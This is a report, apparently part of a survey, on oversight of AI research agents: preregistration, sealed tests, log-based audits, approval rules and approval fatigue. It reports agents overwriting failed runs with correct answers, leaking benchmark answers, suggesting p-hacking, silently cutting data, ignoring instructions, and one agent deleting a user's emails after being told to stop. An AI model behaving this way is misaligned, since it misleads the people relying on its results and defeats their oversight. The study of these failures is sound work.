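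An agent can stop exploring at any time, as long as it completes a confirmation run of fixed length before making any claim and accepts the result. If it repeats the confirmation on new seeds after each failure, an idea with no real benefit has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

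## What plans, logs and automatic checks can catch

An agent that has committed to accepting the result of one confirmation run can still repeat the run after a failure. Software can record the commitment beforehand, block a second run, or detect one in the log afterwards. If software can reliably handle a choice in one of these ways, no human has to approve it.

### A plan registered before the runs

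Preregistration means putting hypotheses, methods and analyses on a dated public record before collecting data. It has long been required for clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it after learning how often published results failed to replicate. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro, who cites these figures, notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This pattern is consistent with registration curbing selective reporting, although researchers who register their plans may also be more careful in other ways.

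Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents has entries for the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for excluding malformed answers. When an agent runs the experiments, the plan also needs an entry for each of the five choice points.

| Choice point | What the plan must state |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The claim, every dataset and metric, and the only grounds for replacing one |
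| Held-out data | Which data guide the search, which give the final score, and how often the agent may query each |
| Baseline tuning | The baseline, the budget for each method and the ranges to search |
| Seeds | The seed numbers, the treatment of crashed runs and the statistics to report |
| Stopping | The number of runs and tests, the threshold, and the conclusion if the result falls short |

A plan for the review sorter could be this short:

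> We will test the claim that the new training method gives a more accurate sorter than the old one on the company's 10,000 film reviews. If a check of 200 random reviews finds more than four wrong labels, we will correct the whole test set and score both methods on it. We will tune on the 1,000 validation reviews. We made 140 trials while inventing the new method, so it gets 30 more and the old method gets 170, starting with its published settings. We will then run each method on seeds 101 to 144, repeat any crashed run once on the same seed, and report any that crash again. After all 88 runs, the scoring program will open the 1,000 test reviews once, and we will do one statistical test. We will claim a gain only if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy lies above zero, and otherwise call the result inconclusive.

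The plan covers only the final comparison. Vaccaro would let the agent explore freely before that, as long as it labels that work as exploratory. The template also allows staged plans, in which early results change the design according to rules written in advance. Departures from the plan are allowed too, if the report discloses and justifies them.

In some systems, the agent must write a short plan before every experiment. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the agent must propose each run on a form that includes a hypothesis, a comparison with the best earlier result and a numerical outcome that would count as failure. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent must add each hypothesis to a research log before it submits the job. These records make it harder for an agent to invent a prediction after seeing the result, but it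 can still write one that is too vague to be proved wrong.

A plan also has to be frozen. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports that its researchers registered their hypotheses and thresholds before a pilot study but had not finished the freezing procedure their registration document prescribed. A program that blocks the runs until the plan is frozen would prevent this.

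### Piloting first and registering later

An agent can run pilots until one works, then preregister that version as if it were the first. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubted in an earlier paper that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because cost used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. To show the risk, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary first number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

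In the template, researchers therefore report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether those results shaped their hypotheses. They also state that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie on both points.

The harm from undisclosed pilots depends on what the agent used them to select. If it pilots 100 ideas on one seed each and registers the best, the new seeds in the registered run remove the luck. But new seeds don't help if it registers only the benchmarks on which its method did best in a pilot, because a real advantage on those benchmarks will persist. They also don't help if it registers a baseline because it looked weak in a pilot. A registered plan can therefore control the choice of seeds and stopping point even when pilots are hidden, but how well it protects against selected benchmarks and weak baselines depends on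 knowing what the agent tried first.

If all of an agent's jobs have to pass through one scheduler, a program can count the jobs that used the same data before the plan was registered and attach the count to the plan. The count can be too low if the agent can run jobs elsewhere, or if a person discards some runs and starts again.

An agent can also register many plans. If it registers 20 comparisons of useless methods, each with a 2.5% chance of a false gain, the chance that at least one shows a gain is about 40%. The registry should therefore keep abandoned plans and show how many there were.

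### The Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines registration with a sealed test and repeated attempts by other agents. Its Discovery Certification Protocol requires the claimant to register the task, model, budget, baseline, selection rule and stopping rule before the run. Each audit, finished or not, uses up part of an error allowance set in advance, which addresses the problem of registering many plans. The agent must commit to its final output before anyone sees the sealed score.

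The output then has to pass up to three gates:

1. It must beat the baseline on the sealed test by a registered minimum, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.
2. Fresh agents get the same model, budget, starting information and web pages, but none of the original agent's experimental results. If any of them reaches nearly the same score, the output fails, because an agent could have produced it without those experiments.
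3. An optional gate gives some agents true experimental results and others uninformative replies, to measure how much the results help.

If none of n fresh agents succeeds, the 99% upper confidence limit on their success rate is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). With 96 agents, the limit is 4.7%, just under the researchers' maximum of 5%. But a route that works one time in 100 has only a 62% chance of working at least once in 96 attempts.

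The protocol is cheap for small tasks. Two audits with all three gates cost $54 and $61. Two other audits used real data, on yacht hulls and radar signals, and in both, none of the 96 fresh agents matched the original. This result is less impressive because the fresh agents had less information. The output was a table of 16 values. The original agent had been given two of them and had measured eight more, while the fresh agents had only the two given values. Both outputs passed the first two gates, but the third was inconclusive.

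The baseline in those two audits filled in the 14 missing values with the average of the two known ones. The protocol can be used to hold a claimant to a registered baseline, but not to judge whether that baseline is good. It also needs an independent authority to hold the sealed test and record when each audit starts. Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves, so none of the audits produced a formal certificate.

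### Rules that the environment enforces

A plan relies on somebody noticing when the agent breaks it, but for some choices the environment can make breaking it impossible. The table lists rules that can be enforced this way. Systems described earlier already use versions of most of them.

| Choice point | Rule | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Lock the data and the scoring script | Make a claim that the benchmarks don't support |
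| Held-out data | Score outside the agent's reach and count its queries | Fit its work gradually to the answers it gets |
| Baseline tuning | Charge each job to a method and stop at that method's budget | Think harder about one method, or charge a job to the wrong one |
| Seeds | Run a fixed list and build the results table from every run | Make an edit that acts like a new seed |
| Stopping | Run the registered number of jobs, then test once | Look for bugs only after a bad result |

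The rules for seeds and stopping come closest to settling those choices on their own. The rules for benchmarks and tuning help only if someone has first chosen well, because locking a file also preserves a bad benchmark.

Checks on held-out data need to track whether the results affect later work, as well as how often the data is queried. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores held-out examples and scores in a separate record and keeps them out of the agent's memory and rankings. If they guide a revision, the system requires new held-out data for the next evaluation. A program can apply this rule without judging why anyone looked at the held-out data.

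Software can also check the details of an experiment against a plan. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that agents short of computing resources silently used less data, trained for less time, or replaced a failed component with a lookup of the answers. Their system writes the required components, minimum data size, baselines and metrics into a machine-readable file. If a job runs out of memory, for example, the agent is allowed to process fewer images at once, but not to shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

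In one system, agents completed 93% of 30 attempts to reproduce published work, but this figure doesn't measure the share of violations the system caught. One of its checks requires the result to agree with the published one, so it can't be used for new experiments, which have no published result. The checks on data size and required components would still work for new experiments.

Enforced rules can also block a justified change. An agent that finds broken labels in a locked benchmark can't repair them, so it needs a way to stop and ask a person.

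### An audit with and without the logs

An audit after the run can cover choices that nobody thought to restrict. Luo and colleagues tested how much material an auditor needs. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, then classified each project as having the fault or not, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

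| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

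When the auditor saw only a project's paper, it did about as well as chance, catching 47% of the faults and raising false alarms on 44.3% of the sound projects. It was more accurate on all four kinds of fault when it had the full record. The study reports a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for each improvement, but its accuracies imply a p-value of roughly 0.002 for the choice of benchmarks, which is still good evidence of an improvement.

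Luo and colleagues planted some of the rarer faults by hand, including data leakage and misuse of metrics. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, then altered the logs to match. The auditor was most accurate on leakage. A fault like this, visible in a few lines of code, may be easier to find than one that develops over hundreds of steps.

A false-alarm rate of 30% would create a lot of extra work for reviewers in practice, because most projects may not have a given fault. Suppose a journal audits 1,000 papers for one fault, and 100 have it. At the overall rates, the auditor flags 78 of the 100 faulty papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones. A reviewer has to read 348 flagged papers to find 78 faults, and the other 22 faults go unnoticed. If the journal checks for all four faults and the errors are independent, about 77% of papers with none of the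 faults will get at least one false alarm.

A newer model would probably do better, but anyone who uses an automatic auditor needs to know both how many faults it catches and how often it raises false alarms on work like theirs.

### Checks by code and checks by models

A more recent study, Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), tested a system that runs fixed checks in ordinary code and then has a model from a different company read the work. In one experiment, 49 reports contained a number that disagreed with the results file or the run log. The fixed check traced each number to its source and flagged all 49. Another 25 results were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the log, and the check flagged none of them. The model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

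Fixed checks are therefore well suited to catching copying errors and invented numbers that contradict the files, which are common in some agents' papers. In Dong's studies, they flagged no sound items. The model caught problems that the fixed checks could not, but it also made mistakes.

The model's mistakes depended heavily on its instructions. When Dong gave it one step of a scientific program but described the whole research problem as the task, it flagged 87.7% of the faulty steps and 68.7% of the correct ones over eight readings. When the task described only that step, the figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. On ordinary programming tasks, the model caught 10.7% of faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% over eight. These faulty programs had already passed the tests their author could see. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Repeating an audit until it finds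 something is like repeating an experiment until it works, because each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm.

Making the auditor check the problems it reports can reduce the burden. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an auditing agent instructed to verify every reported problem before changing the text, and to skip anything ambiguous or merely stylistic.

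### What outsiders can inspect

These audits need records that outsiders often don't have. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* examined the public material for 24 runnable systems.

| Public material | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Prompts | 71% |
| An account of how results were selected | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 38% |

Without the traces, a reader can see from the code what a program does but usually can't tell how many versions came before it. The figure for seeds or traces is fairly reliable, since a second coder agreed with the first on 90% of a small sample of judgements about released material. They agreed on only 60% of judgements about whether a system's method of selecting results was disclosed, and the second coder had read only abstracts. The researchers did not try to rerun the released code, so 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems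 whose public code works.

How records are organized also affects what auditing agents can catch. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system with built-in checkpoints and records of where each result came from. Its users had auditing agents look for test-set leakage and forbidden downloads. Auditing agents were less accurate on the records of two other systems, one of which kept its logs, code, data and figures in a single unstructured folder. DiscoveryAgent's own developers made this comparison, but its conclusion is plausible because an auditor has to find the relevant run before it can check a claim against it.

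Zhang and colleagues compared reviews done with and without the code and logs for their 117 agent-written papers. One AI reviewer read only the manuscripts. Three coding agents then reviewed each paper with read-only access to its code and logs. Scores run from 0 to 10.

| Author of the papers | Manuscript only | With code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
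| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference (5.42). The researchers then inspected the files themselves and judged that none of the 117 papers would meet a top venue's standard. Access to the files also nearly closed the gap between Claude Code and Codex, whose papers had far fewer mismatches between reported results and files.

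The scores fell partly because the two kinds of review used different reviewers and instructions, not only because of the files. The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at judging papers written by humans. It would have accepted 76% of those the conference accepted and 52% of those the conference rejected.

### 936 agents checking one another

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, sharing them on a common server and reviewing each other's work. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, lists the paper as a preprint of 19 November 2026 by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors.

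Before they published the study, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected their own claims, making 32 corrections in total. This shows that agents can correct themselves without a human pointing out the error, but not how reliably they do so, since nobody knows how many of the other 42 had errors to correct.

Agents checked each other well when they read or ran code. An agent editing a journal that one laboratory had founded read the code of three submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

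Referees that read only the text were much less useful because they hardly distinguished broken drafts from corrected versions. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the limitation. Each review cost less than four cents.

Another agent turned 276 of the referees' objections into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 major objections, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion when tested, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An objection based only on the text is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but it can suggest a useful test.

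Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. The two AI judges in that comparison read only text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups in the same study failed a simple test with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not score significantly differently from human ones. If the scores are valid at all, they suggest that the replication process improved the work more than the number of agents did.

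Many of the agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots, so ten reviews may be much less informative than ten independent ones. Maier also reports that the agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking numbers. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect.

### What still gets through

Some choices leave no trace in the logs. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* points out that the missing evidence often consists of analyses that would have refuted a claim but that nobody ran or published. A log can show that an agent ran a new method 200 times and the baseline three times, but not which benchmark it never considered or which bug it didn't look for because the score was good. Luo and colleagues also warn that their auditor may miss faults that never appear in the logs.

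The paper's remedy is to have agents search for ways a claim could fail. This can lead them to run some of the missing analyses, as one agent did when it tested the referees' objections. It works less well when the searching agent shares the assumptions of the agent that made the claim.

Other choices are fully visible, but no rule settles whether they are acceptable. Dong examined 57 faulty programs that three kinds of auditor had all missed. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of them the written specification did not cover what the program should have done. The choice of benchmarks raises the same difficulty. Luo and colleagues' auditor raised more false alarms about it than about any other fault, even with the full record. A program can verify that an agent replaced a benchmark an hour after its method lost on it, and that the labels the agent objected to were wrong. Whether four of the remaining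 benchmarks can support a claim about text classifiers in general depends on what the claim is for, and the plan will contain the answer only if somebody has already decided.

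## Which choices a human should approve

The choice of benchmarks needs human approval because it depends on what the claim will be used for. Developers of research agents disagree about which other choices need approval.

### Where existing systems ask

Some developers require human approval at fixed stages. Luo and colleagues report that human experts must verify the work of the research systems Carl and Zochi before the experiments start, before the write-up, and after it. BLAZE, the system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), has five checkpoints, for the topic, the idea, the experiment, the submission, and ethics and authorship. The experiment checkpoint covers computing cost, data sensitivity and use of resources. A person who checked only these would not find out, for example, that the agent planned to give the baseline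 three trials.

Fixed stages also leave a long gap between checks. If an agent passes the check before its experiments and then runs 300 of them, it can swap a benchmark, move tuning effort to its own method and stop early, all before a human looks again.

Agent Laboratory lets its users give feedback at any stage but doesn't require it. They could therefore weigh in on any choice, but only if they are watching when the agent makes it.

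Other developers don't want the agent to wait for approval at all. The autoresearch and Agentic-imodels loops run without pausing, and so does AutoScientists (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), in which nine agents continuously propose, criticise and run experiments. In a milder version, described in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the agent follows a research plan and written rules, such as changing one variable per experiment, while the researcher reads its report from time to time and adjusts the priorities. The main argument for not waiting is scale. *SciΠvot* (2026) notes that frequent intervention limits how many projects one scientist can supervise.

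Software can do some of the checking. In AutoScientists, an improvement no larger than the measured noise must appear again with a second seed before it replaces the current best version, and hidden test labels stay outside the agents' workspace. *ResearchLoop* (2026) treats an automated system's output as evidence for a claim, but does not let that output automatically authorize the claim.

A last group of systems requests human approval only in certain situations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which the agent asks if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a limit. This rule is sensible for sending emails or deleting files, but it would not require approval for most of the choices in this report. For example, dropping a benchmark on which the agent's method lost can have a high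 estimated chance of success, can be reversed by restoring the file, and saves money.

Another problem with the confidence test is that agents judge their own chances of success poorly. *rTaste* (2026) cites two studies in which agents were overconfident about their success on coding tasks, where success is much easier to recognise than in research.

### Four questions

A better rule would ask what a choice does to the result. Four questions cover most of it.

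*Can the agent undo it?* An agent can retrain a model or restore an old script, but it can't make a test set unseen again after somebody has used the score. How much this matters depends on how long it takes to replace the test set. If the film-review company labels 1,000 new reviews every week, opening the test set too early delays it by a week. If the reviews took a year to collect, the mistake is close to permanent.

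A human should approve choices that change what the final claim means. A new learning rate doesn't change the meaning, but dropping the only benchmark with long reviews narrows a claim about film reviews to one about short film reviews, even if every number in the report is correct.

Software can enforce rules for some choices, such as running a fixed list of seeds or stopping a method at 110 trials, but it can't determine whether a dataset represents the texts that readers care about.

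Whether a choice needs human approval depends partly on whether the agent made it after seeing results. For example, running 40 seeds per method is an ordinary plan if the agent chose that number beforehand, but it is optional stopping if the agent ran 30, found no significant difference and then added ten.

An agent should ask for human approval before doing anything that it can't easily undo or that changes what the experiment's claim means. It should also ask before changing any rule of the comparison once it has seen results. For other choices, if software can enforce a rule, the agent should follow the rule and log what it does. It can make the remaining choices by itself.

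| Choice point | Ask first | Follow a preset rule and log it | Decide freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The set that will support the claim, and any change to it after the first scores | Rerun every method after an approved repair | Which datasets to explore, if the report labels that work exploratory |
| Held-out data | Opening the final test set | Send every validation query through a scorer that counts them | Which validation result to follow up |
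| Baseline tuning | Changing the baseline or either method's budget once scores are known | Spend the planned budget on each method and charge every trial to one of them | Which configuration to try next |
| Seeds | Adding, dropping or replacing seeds outside the rule | Run the listed seeds, repeat crashed runs as planned, report them all | Seeds for debugging and for screening ideas |
| Stopping | Ending or extending the final comparison outside the rule | Run the planned number of jobs and tests | When to abandon an idea during exploration |

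A human can cover all five rows by approving a written plan at the start. After that, the agent needs approval only to open the test set or depart from the plan.

Seeds and tuning mostly belong in the third column because they involve too many decisions for a person to review and a program can count them. The harm comes from comparing methods with unequal numbers of trials or seeds and from leaving runs out, rather than from any single trial or seed. A program detects both problems more reliably than a tired person does.

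A person should approve opening the test set after the last planned run. A scoring program could open it automatically, but it would check only the conditions that somebody thought to write down. A person who looks at the record first may notice that the baseline scores far below its published result, and can have the agent fix that before the test set is used.

Station, a system described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), already uses a similar rule for changes of direction. After a reviewer approves an agent's research proposal, the agent commits to it for 60 ticks, the system's unit of time. To change direction earlier, the agent must file a formal request. The reviewer is instructed to approve most proposals and reject almost all early requests to change.

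### Trying the rule on known cases

Some of the cases in earlier sections fit the table well. An agent that finds wrong labels in a benchmark after losing on it has to ask a human, who can inspect the labels. The change from seed 42 to 137 in Karpathy's loop doesn't need human review, because a locked seed list would have blocked it.

The undisclosed subsets are harder to handle. According to the table, The AI Scientist v2 should have asked before it tested on part of the data. But an agent that uses a subset to save time may not flag it as a change to the benchmark, so it will often fail to ask. The scoring program therefore has to compare the rows the agent used with the rows in the plan and stop the job if they differ. *NORA* (2026), which describes an agent for spatial data science, reports a related risk. When a dataset is missing, the agent may look for another source, change the analysis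 or even reframe the research question, and a human then has to judge whether the new approach is valid.

The table's rules would not prevent two problems. An agent that looks for bugs only after bad scores breaks no rule unless the plan requires equal checks on both methods. Codex also wrote answers to individual Quran transcripts into its program through ordinary edits, which the table lets an agent make freely, and only a score on unseen data exposes this.

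The division in the table is a judgement. No study appears to have compared sign-off rules set separately for each choice point. The nearest evidence is *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven schedules of human intervention in a system that turns an idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. The study ran each schedule on the same ten machine-learning topics and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

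| Schedule | When a human steps in | Valid papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses and experiment design | 8 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft and final quality check | 6 | 3 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, experiment design and final quality check | 10 | 5 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5 |
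| CoPilot | The six points of Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment together | 8 | 7 |

Liu and colleagues report that 87.5% of valid papers were accepted for CoPilot, which asks for approval at three stages, and 50% for Step-by-Step, which asks at every stage. Out of all ten topics, CoPilot had seven accepted papers and Step-by-Step had five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result still counts against the idea that more approval is always better, since Step-by-Step did no better than CoPilot.

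This evidence is less informative about the table above. Liu and colleagues scripted the interventions, so nobody got tired or careless. Many interventions gave expert advice, whereas most of the extra steps in Step-by-Step were approvals without advice. The scores also measured the quality of the papers, not whether a reported gain was real.

In one of the ten topics, the system compared ways of doing cross-validation, which tests a model on several splits of the same data. In the run without a human, all eight methods gave identical results with zero bias. The check for invented numbers passed them because the zeros were real measurements. Another check warned that the conditions were identical, but the system didn't have to stop, so it went on to write the paper. When a person guided the system to verify that the methods gave different results, it produced a usable comparison. An automatic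 warning about the meaning of a result should therefore pause the run and go to a person.

### Approval requests in a project of 300 runs

Suppose the film-review company's agent compares a new training method with the old one. The plan allows 110 trials and then 40 seeds for each method. The new method's 110 trials include those the agent runs while inventing it. That makes 300 runs in total, or 25 hours at five minutes a run.

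During the project, the agent proposes three changes to the plan. It finds wrong labels in one benchmark and proposes correcting them. It also proposes moving 20 trials from the baseline to the new method. After 60 of the 80 final runs, it proposes stopping because the new method is clearly ahead. The human approves the first change and refuses the other two, so the number of runs doesn't change.

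| What the agent asks about | Ask every time | Ask on departure |
|---|---|---|
| The plan for the five choice points | 5 | 1 |
| Starting a run | 300 | 0 |
| Keeping or discarding a version after a tuning trial | 220 | 0 |
| Departures from the plan | 3 | 3 |
| Opening the test set | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 529 | 5 |

If each answer takes ten minutes, an agent that asks every time waits 88 hours for answers to do 25 hours of training. The three departures are an assumption, and a messier project would have more. But even with one departure in every 20 runs, an agent that asks only about departures would make 17 requests.

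*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes a project in which an agent submitted about 150 training jobs over ten weeks, with only nine recorded human interventions, including the original brief. People raised the difficulty of the data, later switched the main benchmark, and ended the programme when progress had stalled. The agent chose every hypothesis and decided which changes to keep. Because the humans stepped in on their own initiative, the project doesn't show how often an agent would have asked for approval.

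A small number of permission requests doesn't by itself show that an agent asks when it should. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a human approves the instructions for each run and would decide any permission request, but none arose in the evaluation runs. The agent may never have needed to ask, or it may not have recognised when it should.

With only five requests, each one can contain enough for a real decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information, typically a command without its effect on the files. A research request can fail in the same way if it shows a change to a configuration file without explaining what happens to the comparison. For the second departure, the human should see something like this:

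> In request 3, the agent asks to move 20 trials from the baseline to the new method because the baseline's last 30 trials brought no improvement. It has seen validation scores for both methods. The plan gives each method 110 trials, but the change would give the new method 130 and the baseline 90, so the report could no longer claim equal tuning. The change can't be undone once the trials have run. If the request is denied, the agent will finish the baseline's trials as planned.

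The sentence about equal tuning makes this decision easy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends that the prompt show whether an action is recoverable. BLAZE also records who decided, when and why, what the decision covered, and a digital fingerprint of the exact version, so an auditor can later reconstruct what the person approved.

### People approve by habit

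Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That rate alone proves little about approval fatigue, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

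According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in one test. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it used them to justify making automatic review the default, but one would expect fatigue to cause such a decline over a session. Under "ask every time", more than 470 of the 529 requests in the example would come after the fiftieth.

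Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans more carefully than single prompts. That is plausible, though plans may simply contain more to object to. The finding supports asking for approval rarely and for whole plans. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation in which reviewers tire as requests pile up. Sending them every action lets more danger through than sending them about two-thirds. The simulation assumes this fatigue, so it shows only what would follow from it.

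The strongest evidence against "ask on departure" comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that reviewed every action.

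This is because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually approved the action when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

Yan's experiment is a good reason to keep the "ask" column short and write firm rules wherever possible, although its participants were handling everyday tasks. An engineer may be more suspicious of a benchmark swap than a consumer is of an unexpected purchase. If the company already knows it won't let an agent end a final comparison early, the plan should forbid it and the software should block it. The default answer to other requests should be no, as it nearly always is in Station. An agent that gets no answer can carry on with the original plan.

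People can also supervise an agent by monitoring its work and interrupting it when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. A supervisor who reads the log once a day and can stop the run may catch problems that would not have appeared in any approval request.

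Letting a system learn when to pause is one possible remedy for habitual approval, but it could make the habit worse. AutoResearchClaw has a feature that does this, and it pauses less often at stages where the researcher nearly always approves. If those approvals come from fatigue or deadline pressure, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns they may, the system will remove pauses at the stages where the researcher has stopped reading.

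### People want good results too

An approver who hopes for a positive result may be no stricter than the agent. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. The agent chooses which analyses to run, but fixed code computes every number in its tables and figures. This prevents invented results but not selective analysis. In some sessions with users who wanted a positive result, the agent suggested p-hacking techniques such as removing data from unfavourable days.

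Daley and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A human was present throughout these sessions, but their approval would have been of little use because they wanted the same thing as the agent.

Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and experiments extended after someone saw interim results. Users may explore freely, but product launch decisions should be based on the metrics, success criteria and duration set before the experiment.

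The company in the example can also choose an approver who gains nothing from the new method, and its software can hide which method a decision would favor until the approver has decided. Someone deciding whether a benchmark's labels are wrong needs to see the labels and know whether the agent has seen scores, but doesn't need to know which method the correction would help. Hiding this takes little extra work, but it fails when the reason for the request reveals the result, as in the request to stop early.

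### The agent may be the better judge

Requiring an agent to ask a person who is worse at designing experiments may seem odd. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test decided what to run, and a fixed coding agent wrote the code, with a limit of 40 hours on one GPU. The researchers compared the models with the best attempt by human experts, 24 of whom worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task.

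Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score with less than half the compute. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Requiring a human to approve each of its experiments would probably make the research slower and worse.

But the people who designed the tasks had already made most of the choices in the "ask first" column. They fixed the data, the scoring rule and the budget, and the model never saw its test scores. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring rule and the validation data, so the model had to find its own measure of progress. Without them, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not faced the harder version.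 The drop still suggests that skill at improving a score doesn't fully carry over to deciding what the score should be.

Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest humans measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored single-run gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. Across all the models, the most common violation in the submissions the researchers threw out was training on the validation set. But official submissions from the best current models had no violations.

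These findings fit the division in the table, where the agent picks the experiments, software makes it run enough seeds, and a human approves the measure of success. Human approval is needed even if the human judges experiments no better than the agent, because the company knows what it needs the sorter for and the agent knows only what the company has told it.

### Written instructions fade

An agent can also forget that it has to ask for approval. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

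In pilot runs, the agents had committed to one approach too early, so the researchers told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The agents acknowledged this instruction but later ignored it. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both also exceeded the paper's length limit, and one never got the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions as the system compressed their growing record of the project.

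Two case studies can't show how common this problem is, but it could easily affect a sign-off rule, which an agent may read days before having to apply it. Adding more written rules may not help, since SciΠvot notes that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her inbox after she had told it to "confirm before acting", and carried on when she told it to stop.

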